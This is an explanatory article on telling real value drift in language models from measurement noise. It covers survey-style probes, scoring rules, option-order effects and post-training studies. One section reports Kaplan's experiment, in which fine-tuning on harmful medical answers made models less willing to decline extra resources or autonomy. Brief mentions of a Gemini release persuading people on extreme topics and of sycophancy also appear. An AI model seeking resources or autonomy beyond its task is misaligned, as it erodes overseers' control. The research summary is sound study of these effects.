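# Telling real value drift from measurement noise in language models

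## What a value measurement is, and what counts as drift

Value drift in a language model is a change, during training, in what the model tends to favour on questions that call for judgement as well as facts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting one fragment of text after another, using billions of numerical weights that training adjusts. When asked whether a country should stop immigration, a model will often lean one way, while an earlier version of it may lean the other way or not at all. Researchers track this by asking both versions many such questions and reducing the answers to a number, the value score. But the score also moves when the model has not changed, because somebody reworded a question or asked it again.

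### Checkpoints and post-training

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A researcher with access to a checkpoint can run and question it like a finished model. Pretraining, the long first phase, teaches a model to continue text of every kind. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes standard post-training as two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers to sample instructions. Preference optimization then pushes it towards answers that people preferred and away from those they rejected, typically by reinforcement learning, in which answers earn a numerical reward.

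A model can come out of these stages with different positions on immigration and abortion even if neither stage had much to do with those topics. Testing the finished model reveals its positions but not where they came from. Testing intermediate checkpoints can show when the positions appeared, and so which data or algorithm to examine. Another reason to test repeatedly is that companies update their models often, and findings about the last version may no longer hold. Lin (2027) writes in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that evidence that a test gives steady results expires with each new version.

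### Three ways of getting a score

The earliest method borrows from opinion polling. The model gets a question and a fixed list of answers. For example, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) includes the question "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" with the options yes and no. Other surveys use a scale, such as four steps from strongly agree to strongly disagree. The value score may be the share of answers on one side or the average position on the scale.

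A forced choice requires the language model to pick between two outcomes, such as saving 10 lives in the United States or 10 lives in Nigeria. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) takes this example from earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues. After many such choices, a statistical model can rank the outcomes from their wins and losses, much as chess ratings rank players.

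Free text is closest to how people use chatbots. Bhatia and colleagues asked a model questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and collected five replies to each. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each reply supported immigration, opposed it or stayed neutral. They averaged these estimates over 50 questions on the topic. The drift in support between two checkpoints is the later average minus the earlier one.

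Everything between the model and its score is part of the instrument: the questions and their wording, the order of the options, the answer format, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and the scoring rule, including any judge.

### What a score is made of

A simple model from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits, splits any score into parts:

score = tendency + instrument effect + random error

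The tendency is the quantity of interest, the average result a checkpoint would give over endless repeats of every fair way of asking. The instrument effect is a constant push that comes from one particular way of asking. Random error is whatever differs when somebody runs the same test again. Subtracting the score of one checkpoint from the score of a later one gives:

change in score = change in tendency + change in instrument effect + difference between the two random errors

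If a question's wording raises support for one side by five points at both checkpoints, those five points cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026), a study of human respondents, gives the example of adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion. More people may then give a pro-life answer, but if the word appears both times, both results rise by about the same amount and the difference between them stays about the same.

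Random errors do not cancel in this way, because they are independent from one test to the next. If each score has a typical error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a typical error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A rise in support for immigration from 52 to 56 per cent would be an ordinary result for two tests of an unchanged checkpoint.

Training can also change the instrument effect so that it no longer cancels between checkpoints. Suppose post-training makes a model more likely to choose whichever option comes first. Option order then has a larger effect at the later checkpoint, and the score changes even if the model's values do not. Psychometricians call the condition that rules this out measurement invariance. Training may also change the size of the random error. Moore and colleagues found that chat models mostly answered related questions less consistently than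 the base models they came from, so the later of two checkpoints may be noisier.

People who report drift can mean different things by it. Some mean only that the score changed, which readers can check by comparing two numbers. Others mean that a checkpoint's tendencies changed. That is a claim about one pair of saved models, and supporting it requires a difference too large for random error to explain and an instrument that worked the same way on both. Others mean that a training recipe changes tendencies, which is a claim about models that nobody has trained yet. Evidence for that claim has to come from several training runs, because two models trained with the same recipe and dataset can differ merely because they had different random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random parts of training).

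Because answers are so easy to collect, it is easy to mistake evidence about one checkpoint for evidence about the training recipe. Lin warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence interval artificially narrow. A thousand answers can measure one checkpoint rather well, but they are a sample of one for the recipe, like a drug trial that takes a single patient's temperature a thousand times. That limitation is acceptable for a company about to release that checkpoint, but not for a researcher who claims that preference optimization makes models more neutral.

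### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Repeating it with the same prompt and settings tests what psychologists call test-retest reliability. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions that differ in wording but share a meaning. Such versions are hard to write. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, includes two similar questions. One asks the model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like the user to do some activity. The other asks how much the model would personally enjoy the activity, on the same scale but with 50 marked as neutral. A gap between the two ratings may not be all noise, because liking that somebody else does something is not quite the same as enjoying it oneself, and the labelled midpoint could draw answers towards it.

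A measure is valid to the extent that it measures what it is named for, and its reliability limits how valid it can be. Lin gives the example of a thermometer that reads 98.6, then 103.2, then 95.1 degrees Fahrenheit on the same healthy person. That thermometer is useless for detecting fever, whatever the theory behind it. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 limits the correlation to about 0.63. Established questionnaires for people commonly have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90, but many current measurements of language models fall well below that under realistic conditions.

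A measurement can give the same result every time and still be wrong. A fever thermometer in boiling water will show its maximum reading every time. At temperature zero, a setting that makes a language model always pick the most probable next fragment of text, the model repeats itself almost perfectly. This makes test-retest reliability look very high, but people may ordinarily use the model at other settings, where it may behave differently. Some models also agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. If "agree" always counts towards the same value in a survey, such a model would get a steady score, but the score would measure its readiness to agree rather than the value.

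### How steady people are

Human answers are a useful baseline here, though survey researchers have found for at least 75 years that about a quarter of respondents change their answer when asked the same question twice. Jenke and King, political scientists at the University of Houston and Harvard, drew on 59 surveys and concluded that neither of two rival explanations, respondents who never had an opinion and bad questions, accounts for most of these changes.

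In their basic design, a respondent makes a choice, for instance between two political candidates with different lists of attributes. The survey then asks a few similar questions as a distraction and repeats the first question word for word. Only moments have passed, so nothing in the world has given the respondent a reason to switch. Memory does not seem to interfere, since none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with this set-up mentioned seeing a repeat. Across 53 of the surveys, an average of 23.0 per cent of respondents gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they were choosing at random.

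The two researchers compared four questions from a major American election survey with reworded versions that fixed known faults. None of the four differences in instability was distinguishable from zero. They then removed most of the doubt about what respondents should want by telling them that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better one for them, and asked for votes in four separate races. The best strategy is to pick A every time, but 45 per cent did not stick to one candidate. Over eight experiments of this kind, an average of 50.5 per cent did not.

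Jenke and King trace much of the instability to randomness in the respondents themselves. Many people seem to choose each answer about as often as the odds favour it, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who gives one of two possible answers with probability *p* will change answers between two askings with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.87 this is 23 per cent, so a respondent can strongly favour one answer and still reverse at the average rate. The question matters at the extremes. Respondents almost never changed their answer about their gender, while 53 per cent of answers changed on a convoluted seven-point item about environmental regulation.

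A language model also draws its answers from probabilities, so the same arithmetic applies. Unlike a person, it keeps no memory from one fresh conversation to the next, so a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times and estimate *p* directly. In 2024 Moore and colleagues assembled more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. The large models they tested were at least as consistent as their 165 human participants, both across paraphrases and across related questions, although several studies had by then found models too erratic to hold values. Chat models, like the human participants, were less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights.

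### Whether there is anything to drift

Some researchers doubt that language models have stable values, in which case it would be a mistake to talk of drift. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, describe a view of language models as text generators that can play countless characters and have no evaluative core. They tested the opposite view, that stable values emerge as models grow. They wrote each of 100 statements in seven versions, expressing the same consideration from weak to strong, and set every version against the same alternatives. A coherent chooser should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3 per cent of the comparisons without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure, but the result is hard to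 reconcile with a coherent system of values.

Some survey results also support sceptics. Khan and colleagues found that trivial format changes often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) placed the same choices inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Across 1.2 million choices by five models, the task made far more difference than paraphrasing did. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The paper concludes that a reported preference is a measurement in a particular context and should not be treated as a fixed property of the model.

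None of this prevents a comparison of checkpoints. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which let them study 20 models without deciding whether any of them is conscious. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a stronger thesis, dispositionalism, which holds that desires are dispositions. In some versions, dispositions to act are enough, with no conscious experience needed. Readers who find that too generous can still measure drift in what the philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls quasi-desires. A model has a quasi-desire if its behaviour makes sense as if it had the desire, whether or not it really does.

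Varying answers are not a major obstacle either, as long as one compares distributions. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and represented each model as a cloud of answers instead of a single point. They report that the answers fluctuate around a stable centre. Part of their evidence for that centre comes from an emoji-prediction task, which is not closely related to values, but the same method can be used to measure how far a model's cloud of answers about values shifts.

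The sceptics' findings limit what a drift claim can cover. A change that appears when a model answers bare questions may be absent when it writes a news article, so the claim has to include the test conditions. Broad claims probably generalise better than detailed ones, since Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad order of outcomes across categories survived the change of task while rankings within a category often did not. Only choices that depend on what the options are about can show a change in values. A model that always picks option A has a stable disposition, but that disposition isn't a value, because it doesn't depend on how the model weighs lives in Nigeria, for example. Wang and colleagues therefore randomised which option came first, estimated each model's bias towards a position and removed it from the scores.

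## How far values have been seen to move during post-training

A measurement error of three points hardly matters if training moves a value score by 40 points, but it can hide a two-point shift. Published studies have found shifts of both sizes. The largest come from experiments in which researchers deliberately instilled a value. Ordinary training data has produced anything from no visible change to a rise of nearly 40 points.

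### Ordinary fine-tuning data

Bhatia and colleagues drew their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. They used GPT-4o to turn the prompts into questions and to drop those that involved no clash of values, then picked 50 questions on each of 11 topics, 550 in all. They sampled five replies per question from each checkpoint at temperature 0.7. Averaging GPT-4o's stance estimates over a topic gives three numbers, for support, neutrality and opposition, which add up to 1.

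The paper's name for the drift from checkpoint *t* to a later checkpoint *t′* is drift magnitude:

drift magnitude = *v*(*t′*) − *v*(*t*)

Here *v* is the average probability of one stance, such as neutrality on immigration. Drift time measures how early in training the change happened:

drift time = (steps until *v* comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its most extreme value) ÷ (all steps from *t* to *t′*)

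A drift time of 0.09 means that the score had nearly reached its peak or low point after 9 per cent of the training.

The researchers fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama-3 base models and two of Alibaba's Qwen-3 base models on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral score on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised that score by only 0.01 but raised the model's support for immigration by 0.15.

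The datasets themselves differ in the same way. In a similar stance test on related examples from each dataset, 72.3 per cent of those from WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those from Alpaca were supportive. But in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent were balanced answers. Much of the rise in neutrality may therefore come from refusals, which this score does not distinguish from balanced answers.

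The base models also got a slightly different prompt from the later checkpoints, with "Response:" added at the end to get them to answer, so some of the 0.38 could come from the prompt change. The comparison between the two datasets is safer because both runs started from the same base model, and its score cancels out when one drift is subtracted from the other.

### Preference optimization

The team then continued training with three preference-optimization algorithms. PPO trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards the language model for answers that this model rates highly and penalises it for moving far from its starting point. DPO skips the separate model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. SimPO works like DPO but without the frozen copy. On UltraFeedback,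 a public dataset of 60,908 preference pairs, the three algorithms changed support and opposition by the amounts below, with support first. Neutrality fell each time by about the sum of the two changes.

| Algorithm | Climate action | Immigration | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | +0.27 / −0.03 | +0.18 / −0.01 | +0.11 / 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.01 / +0.10 | +0.02 / +0.10 | +0.07 / +0.06 |
| PPO | +0.20 / −0.01 | +0.11 / 0.00 | +0.05 / +0.01 |

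Bhatia and colleagues describe this drift as minimal. That description fits the results on abortion better than those on climate action, where SimPO raised support by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. SimPO moved answers on climate action from neutral to supportive, while DPO moved them from neutral to opposed, although both used the same preference pairs. With one reported run of each, it is hard to say how much of that difference comes from the algorithms and how much from chance variation between runs.

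The researchers suspected that ordinary preference data has little effect because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, the first with the supportive answers marked as preferred and the second with the opposing ones. Training the smaller Llama model with DPO raised its support for abortion by 0.84 on the first version and its opposition by 0.90 on the second. PPO changed neither score by more than 0.01. The effect also depended on the topic and the model. Training on the opposing answers with DPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.46 in the same Llama model but by only 0.16 in a Qwen model.

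The published curves have 95 per cent confidence intervals, and two of the researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels by hand. But the paper does not report repeating any training run with a new random seed, and each question has only one wording. The intervals therefore do not show whether another run or reworded questions would give the same drift.

Drift time needs extra caution because its definition depends on measurement noise. A less precise test has a wider confidence interval, which the curve enters sooner, so drift looks faster. The formula also gives a drift time when nothing has moved. For example, PPO training on the supportive answers changed support for immigration by 0.00 but had a drift time of 0.34.

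### Controlled mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more tightly. They selected American survey questions with fixed answer choices on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This gave 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They built the training data from half of each set, with 25 rewordings of each question, then tested the models on the original wording of these "covered" questions and, separately, on the uncovered half.

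Each pair of groups had eleven training sets with the same prompts. The sets differed only in the share of answers that came from the first group, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. Three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, went through five training paths. One path was supervised fine-tuning alone, and the others added DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with their average.

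The agreement score shows which group a model sides with:

agreement score = *n*₁ ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, and *n*₂ is the same count for the second group. Suppose a model matches the Democrats on 71 questions, the Republicans on 27 and neither on 2. Its agreement score is 71 ÷ (71 + 27), or about 0.72. A score of 0.5 would mean that it matches both groups equally often. If 60 per cent of its training examples gave the Democratic answer, the model has amplified the imbalance by about 12 percentage points.

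Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.72 after fine-tuning on a mixture that was 60 per cent Democratic and 0.26 when the share was 40 per cent, so a 20-point difference in the data produced a 46-point difference in the score. Across the eight unbalanced mixtures between the extremes, supervised fine-tuning amplified the imbalance on covered questions by an average of 13 to 17 points out of a possible 25, depending on the model and the pair of groups. When DPO and then GRPO followed fine-tuning, the amplification was much smaller, at 0.2 to 8.4 points. On uncovered questions, the scores still followed the mixture but mostly moved less than it did.

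Some of this amplification comes from the scoring rule, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60 per cent on every question could match the proportions in its training data exactly, yet its agreement score would be 1. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification on covered questions persisted but shrank for all five paths, most of all for supervised fine-tuning. When the models wrote out some reasoning before answering, their scores also came close to the proportions in the data.

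The team repeated the party experiments with two more random seeds and saw the same overall pattern, but reversing the order of the options usually reversed the effect of the mixture. They did not measure drift from the base models, because those models chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of questions in every set.

### What later training undoes and passes on

To see whether further training can remove a learned opinion, the researchers took eleven Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each one again on each of the eleven mixtures. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a mixture between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic could bring every checkpoint to equal agreement. DPO on a balanced mixture left the checkpoints close to where they had started, and those with extreme scores needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach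 equal agreement. When GRPO followed a DPO stage on the original mixture, 4 of the 11 Llama checkpoints, 5 of the 11 Qwen checkpoints and 8 of the 11 OLMo checkpoints did not reach equal agreement, whatever the final mixture.

Checkpoints with similar scores could also differ in how easily their answers changed. Liu and colleagues took two-stage models that had all ended up favouring Democratic answers and halved the weight changes from the last training stage. This switched 59 per cent of Democratic answers to Republican ones in models that had favoured Republican answers after the first stage, but 1 per cent in models that had favoured Democratic answers all along. A drift measurement based on the agreement score alone would miss this difference.

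The smallest shifts came from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. The researchers paired teachers that leaned towards opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 non-opinion questions about common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained small student models on those answers. On covered questions, the agreement scores of paired teachers differed by 62.8 points on average, while those of their students differed by 1.5, 3.6 or 5.6 points, depending on the student model. On uncovered questions, the gap was 29.2 points for teachers and 1.0 to 3.8 points for students.

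With 100 test questions, switching one answer from one group's side to the other moves the agreement score by about a point, so a gap of 1.5 points between two students could result from one or two answers. The effect is credible because the average gap was positive for every student model, task type, pair of groups and training path of the teacher, but someone comparing a single pair of checkpoints could easily miss it.

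### Planted shifts as known signals

When ordinary training changes a value score, researchers can't check the measurement because nobody knows the true change. They can partly solve this problem by deliberately shifting a model's values. They choose which way to push the model and how hard, then see whether their test detects the change.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The test concerned something else: whether the models would decline chances to gain more resources or autonomy than their task needed. Every version had the same questions and the same amount of training. Kaplan compared each one with a version trained only on correct answers, because a comparison with the original model would have mixed in the effects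 of fine-tuning as such. The share of answers that declined these chances changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 | 0.0 | not tested |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 | not tested |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | −30.6 |

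Planting shifts with a series of training doses is more useful than planting one large shift. If the score moves further with each larger dose, the test is probably responding to the training, and the smallest dose it detects indicates its sensitivity. A test that detects only a 43-point change would miss most of the shifts that UltraFeedback caused. Kaplan also took two sets of answers from each unchanged model to check for false alarms, since a test that often finds a difference between those sets would also report drift where there is none.

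However, the share of harmful training data does not reliably indicate how far a model's values moved. When 75 per cent of the data was harmful, Qwen appeared almost unchanged if it reasoned before answering, but 30 points worse if it did not. Kaplan also found that the model's internal activations had shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, so the flat scores reflected the test conditions rather than a failure of the training. In other cases, training does not have the intended effect. When Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model to prefer answers supporting racism, its support score fell by 0.07.

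Testing the planted behaviour directly helps to tell these cases apart. With reasoning off, the Qwen model trained only on harmful answers gave harmful advice on 54 per cent of medical questions that were not in its training data, so it had clearly learned what Kaplan was trying to teach. The test questions should also differ from the training material. A model trained on 25 rewordings of a survey question may have learned the answer to that question without a broader change in its values, so the questions not covered in training are the better test in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

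Planted shifts can also show that a score is too broad. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour and found clear shifts in two, but the overall score did not move. Choosing the most promising behaviours after such a run tends to exaggerate their shifts, because a large result is partly luck. For seeking resources, the first estimate was a drop of about 18 points, compared with a drop of 12 on newly written questions.

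### Changes between released versions

Outsiders can rarely test the intermediate checkpoints of commercial models, so they compare finished versions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives a political consistency score to successive releases, averaging how consistent a model's sentiment and helpfulness are across politically polarized pairs. GPT-5 scored 64.7 per cent, GPT-5.1 52.1, GPT-5.2 43.0 and GPT-5.5 57.2. Most of the fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from consistency in helpfulness, which dropped 36 points, while consistency in sentiment dropped 7. xAI's Grok 4 scored 50.5 per cent, Grok 4.1 Fast 67.5 and Grok 4.3 48.4. The scores come without error margins, so it is unclear how much of these swings is noise.

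Some models change far more than others between versions. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that the score for benevolence (caring for people close to you) rose from −0.22 to 0.92 between the September 2024 and January 2025 versions of Mistral Small. Self-direction (valuing independent thought and action) rose from −0.38 to 0.60. GPT-4o's benevolence scores stayed between 0.53 and 0.79. Changes can also reverse direction. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) compares the March, May and June 2025 releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The May release very often tried to persuade people on extreme topics, and the June release did so much less often than either earlier release.

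Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations of each of four open model lines, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on trustworthiness benchmarks. Noise alone would make the average size of a change between neighbouring generations greater than zero, because random rises and falls both count as changes. The team therefore calculated the average expected without drift. Across 36,000 individual results, the observed average was well above it.

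Scoring can also hide a real change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers had changed between releases, but counting refusals as neutral hid the change in the average score. The study could not establish whether xAI had intended the change. No one can repeat the comparison with a better instrument because Grok 3 is no longer available.

A provider can update the model behind a name without changing the name. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Researchers who want to estimate noise by repeating a test should therefore run the repeats close together.

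## How wording, option order and answer format move the score

The way researchers ask a question can change a value score. One example comes from the World Values Survey, which records people's beliefs around the world. Respondents rate how important family is in their life by choosing one of four answers, from "very important" to "not important at all". Several research teams have put this question to language models, but not all in the same way.

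### From question to score

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, reworded "your life" as "human life" so that models would refuse less often. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, kept "your life" and tested typing errors, synonyms and complete paraphrases. A paraphrase can easily change a question's meaning slightly. Moore and colleagues checked 657 English cases on controversial topics and removed three paraphrases that did. In one pair, the first question was whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second was whether offering one is the government's responsibility.

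A researcher can list the answer options in forward or reverse order and label them with letters, numbers or nothing. Some surveys also include a "don't know" or neutral middle option, which changes more than the presentation because it lets the model avoid taking a side.

The model then assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the prompt. A scoring rule converts these probabilities, or text sampled from them, into a probability for each of the four answers. Finally, the researcher gives the answers values, such as 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and uses the answer probabilities to calculate the average value. If the probabilities are 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent, the family score is 0.87. If listing the options in reverse changes the probabilities to 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, the score falls to 0.75, although the model's weights are the same.

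### Position and label

Reversing a list of options can change a model's answer because the model may favour a position, such as the last option, or a label, such as the letter A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that "A" may be more common than "D" in English text, so a model gives it a higher probability whichever option it labels.

Suppose a model would answer yes to some question 60 per cent of the time if presentation had no effect. Being listed first adds 10 points to an option's probability, and being listed second takes 10 away. The label A adds 5 points and the label B takes 5 away. There are four ways to present the options:

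| Option list | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| A. Yes, B. No | 60 + 10 + 5 = 75% |
| A. No, B. Yes | 60 − 10 − 5 = 45% |
| B. Yes, A. No | 60 + 10 − 5 = 65% |
| B. No, A. Yes | 60 − 10 + 5 = 55% |

Most researchers would use only the first two lists. From the 30-point gap between them, they could tell that presentation matters, but not whether position or label causes the gap. With all four lists, they can separate the two effects. Yes averages 70 per cent when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, a position effect of 20 points. It averages 65 per cent with the label A and 55 per cent with the label B, a label effect of 10 points. The first two lists still average to the correct 60 per cent, so they are enough for a researcher who only wants to remove both effects.

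The scoring rule can make the distortion much worse. If it counts only the most probable answer, the score is 100 per cent yes for the first list and 0 per cent for the second.

Models can favour an option's position or label even when the two options are opposites. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) put questions about social stereotypes to models twice, swapping the two options the second time. A model called Laya chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people". Across the question categories, swapping the options changed 2.5 to 6.4 per cent of answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and 38.3 to 72.6 per cent of answers from a base model with 0.8 billion parameters. Random guessing would change about half of the answers, so the highest rates suggest a consistent bias towards one position or label.

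Studies often don't show whether a model favours an option's label or its position. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D on 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions, but D was always the last option. Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine of their models chose an answer more often when it moved from first place to last. The increase ranged from 5 per cent to more than twentyfold. When they reversed the options in the family question, each number moved with its text, which isolates the effect of position. However, they describe their general method as keeping the numbers in order.

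The direction of the effect also differs between models. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, an earlier study of 43 models, found that they tended to favour answers labelled A, whereas some models in the study of pedagogical knowledge avoided D. The direction can also reverse within one model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models give way to users' opinions, detected order effects in 20 of 90 test conditions, mostly with GPT-5 mini. That model leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view openly, but towards the last option by 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format. A correction estimated in one format may therefore make the score less accurate in another.

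### Three ways to read an answer

Even with a fixed prompt, researchers can read a model's answer in different ways. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared the three most common ones. The first looks only at the next fragment of text, or token, that the model would write. The model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. Researchers keep the logits of the option labels and turn them into probabilities:

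*p*ᵢ = exp(*l*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*l*ⱼ)

Here *l*ᵢ is the logit of option *i*'s label, and the sum runs over all the labels. This method is fast and needs no sampling, but it ignores everything else the model might have written. Suppose a model starts its reply with "1" 30 per cent of the time, "2" 10 per cent of the time and "I", as in "I would say", 60 per cent of the time. The formula gives option 1 a probability of 30 ÷ 40, or 75 per cent. But if two thirds of the replies that start with "I" end with option 2 and the rest end with option 1, the complete replies are evenly split.

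A label can also correspond to more than one token. Some models put most of their probability on "A" with a space in front, which is a different token from "A" alone. Shen and colleagues found that choosing the wrong token could change the final answer on more than half of the questions.

The second method scores each complete answer, such as "A. Very important". It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. For an answer of *n* tokens, where *P*(*t*ₖ) is the probability of token *k* given everything before it:

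PPL = (*P*(*t*₁) × *P*(*t*₂) × … × *P*(*t*ₙ))^(−1/*n*)

*p*ᵢ = (1 ÷ PPLᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (1 ÷ PPLⱼ)

The exponent averages over the tokens, which brings the options' scores closer together. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 90 per cent and the letter B 10 per cent, and the three tokens after each letter are certain. The values of 1 ÷ PPL are then 0.97 and 0.56, so option A ends up with 63 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under the first method.

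The third method samples *N* replies and counts how many choose each option:

*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ ÷ *N*

Sampling answers comes closest to what users see, but small samples miss unlikely answers. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes the more probable tokens even more likely, five samples have an 81 per cent chance of missing an option that had a 10 per cent probability before the temperature was applied.

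Sampled replies may also contain no usable answer. Shen and colleagues divide such a reply equally among the options, whereas other researchers drop it. If six of ten replies to the family question are "very important" and four are refusals, the score is 0.80 under the first rule and 1.00 under the second. The choice of rule rarely matters when there are few refusals. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, discarded about 2 per cent of replies to a plainly worded questionnaire, and fewer when they requested a fixed output format. But in Rupprecht and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B gave no answer on the scale in 91.3 per cent of cases when asked about elections. A change in how often a model refuses could then look like a change in its view of elections.

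How researchers read a model's answers affects how much those answers change with option order and lettering. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten models predict how people with given backgrounds would answer political surveys. They presented the options in four ways, with or without letters and in the original or the reverse order, and measured agreement between the four sets of answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers read the first token, 0.74 when they forced the model to write out one of the options, and 0.76 when the model replied freely and then classified its own reply. For the smallest models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method exceeded 0.34. The task was to imitate other people, so the figures may differ for a model's own values.

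*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. The team gave seven models the same tests with 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. When the team scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another model read the written answers and judged whether they were correct. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed closely with that model. Value questions have no correct answers for a judge to look up, but the result is still a good reason to suspect the scoring rule before attributing the variation to the model.

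### How far the answers move

Khan and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with four-point scales at temperature zero. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full answer text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human answers to the same survey.

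One step on a four-point scale is 0.333 after rescaling, so an average shift of 0.114 is equivalent to about a third of the answers moving one step in the same direction. The experiment does not show why the answers shifted, because reversing the options changed both the position and the number of every answer. The numbers stayed in order, so 1 could change from "very important" to "not at all important".

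The comparison with countries is a serious problem for any claim that a model thinks more like the French than the Germans. It matters less for drift, because a constant format effect cancels out if both measurements use the same format. The formats may differ when a researcher compares a new checkpoint with a score from someone else's paper.

Shen and colleagues tested whether any of their three scoring methods removes such effects. They asked open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 206 questions from the World Values Survey, using three prompt styles: a plain instruction, the same instruction with the start of the model's reply supplied, and one with a worked example about which animal lives in water. They also changed the option labels from letters to numbers and, separately, moved "very important" from A to D.

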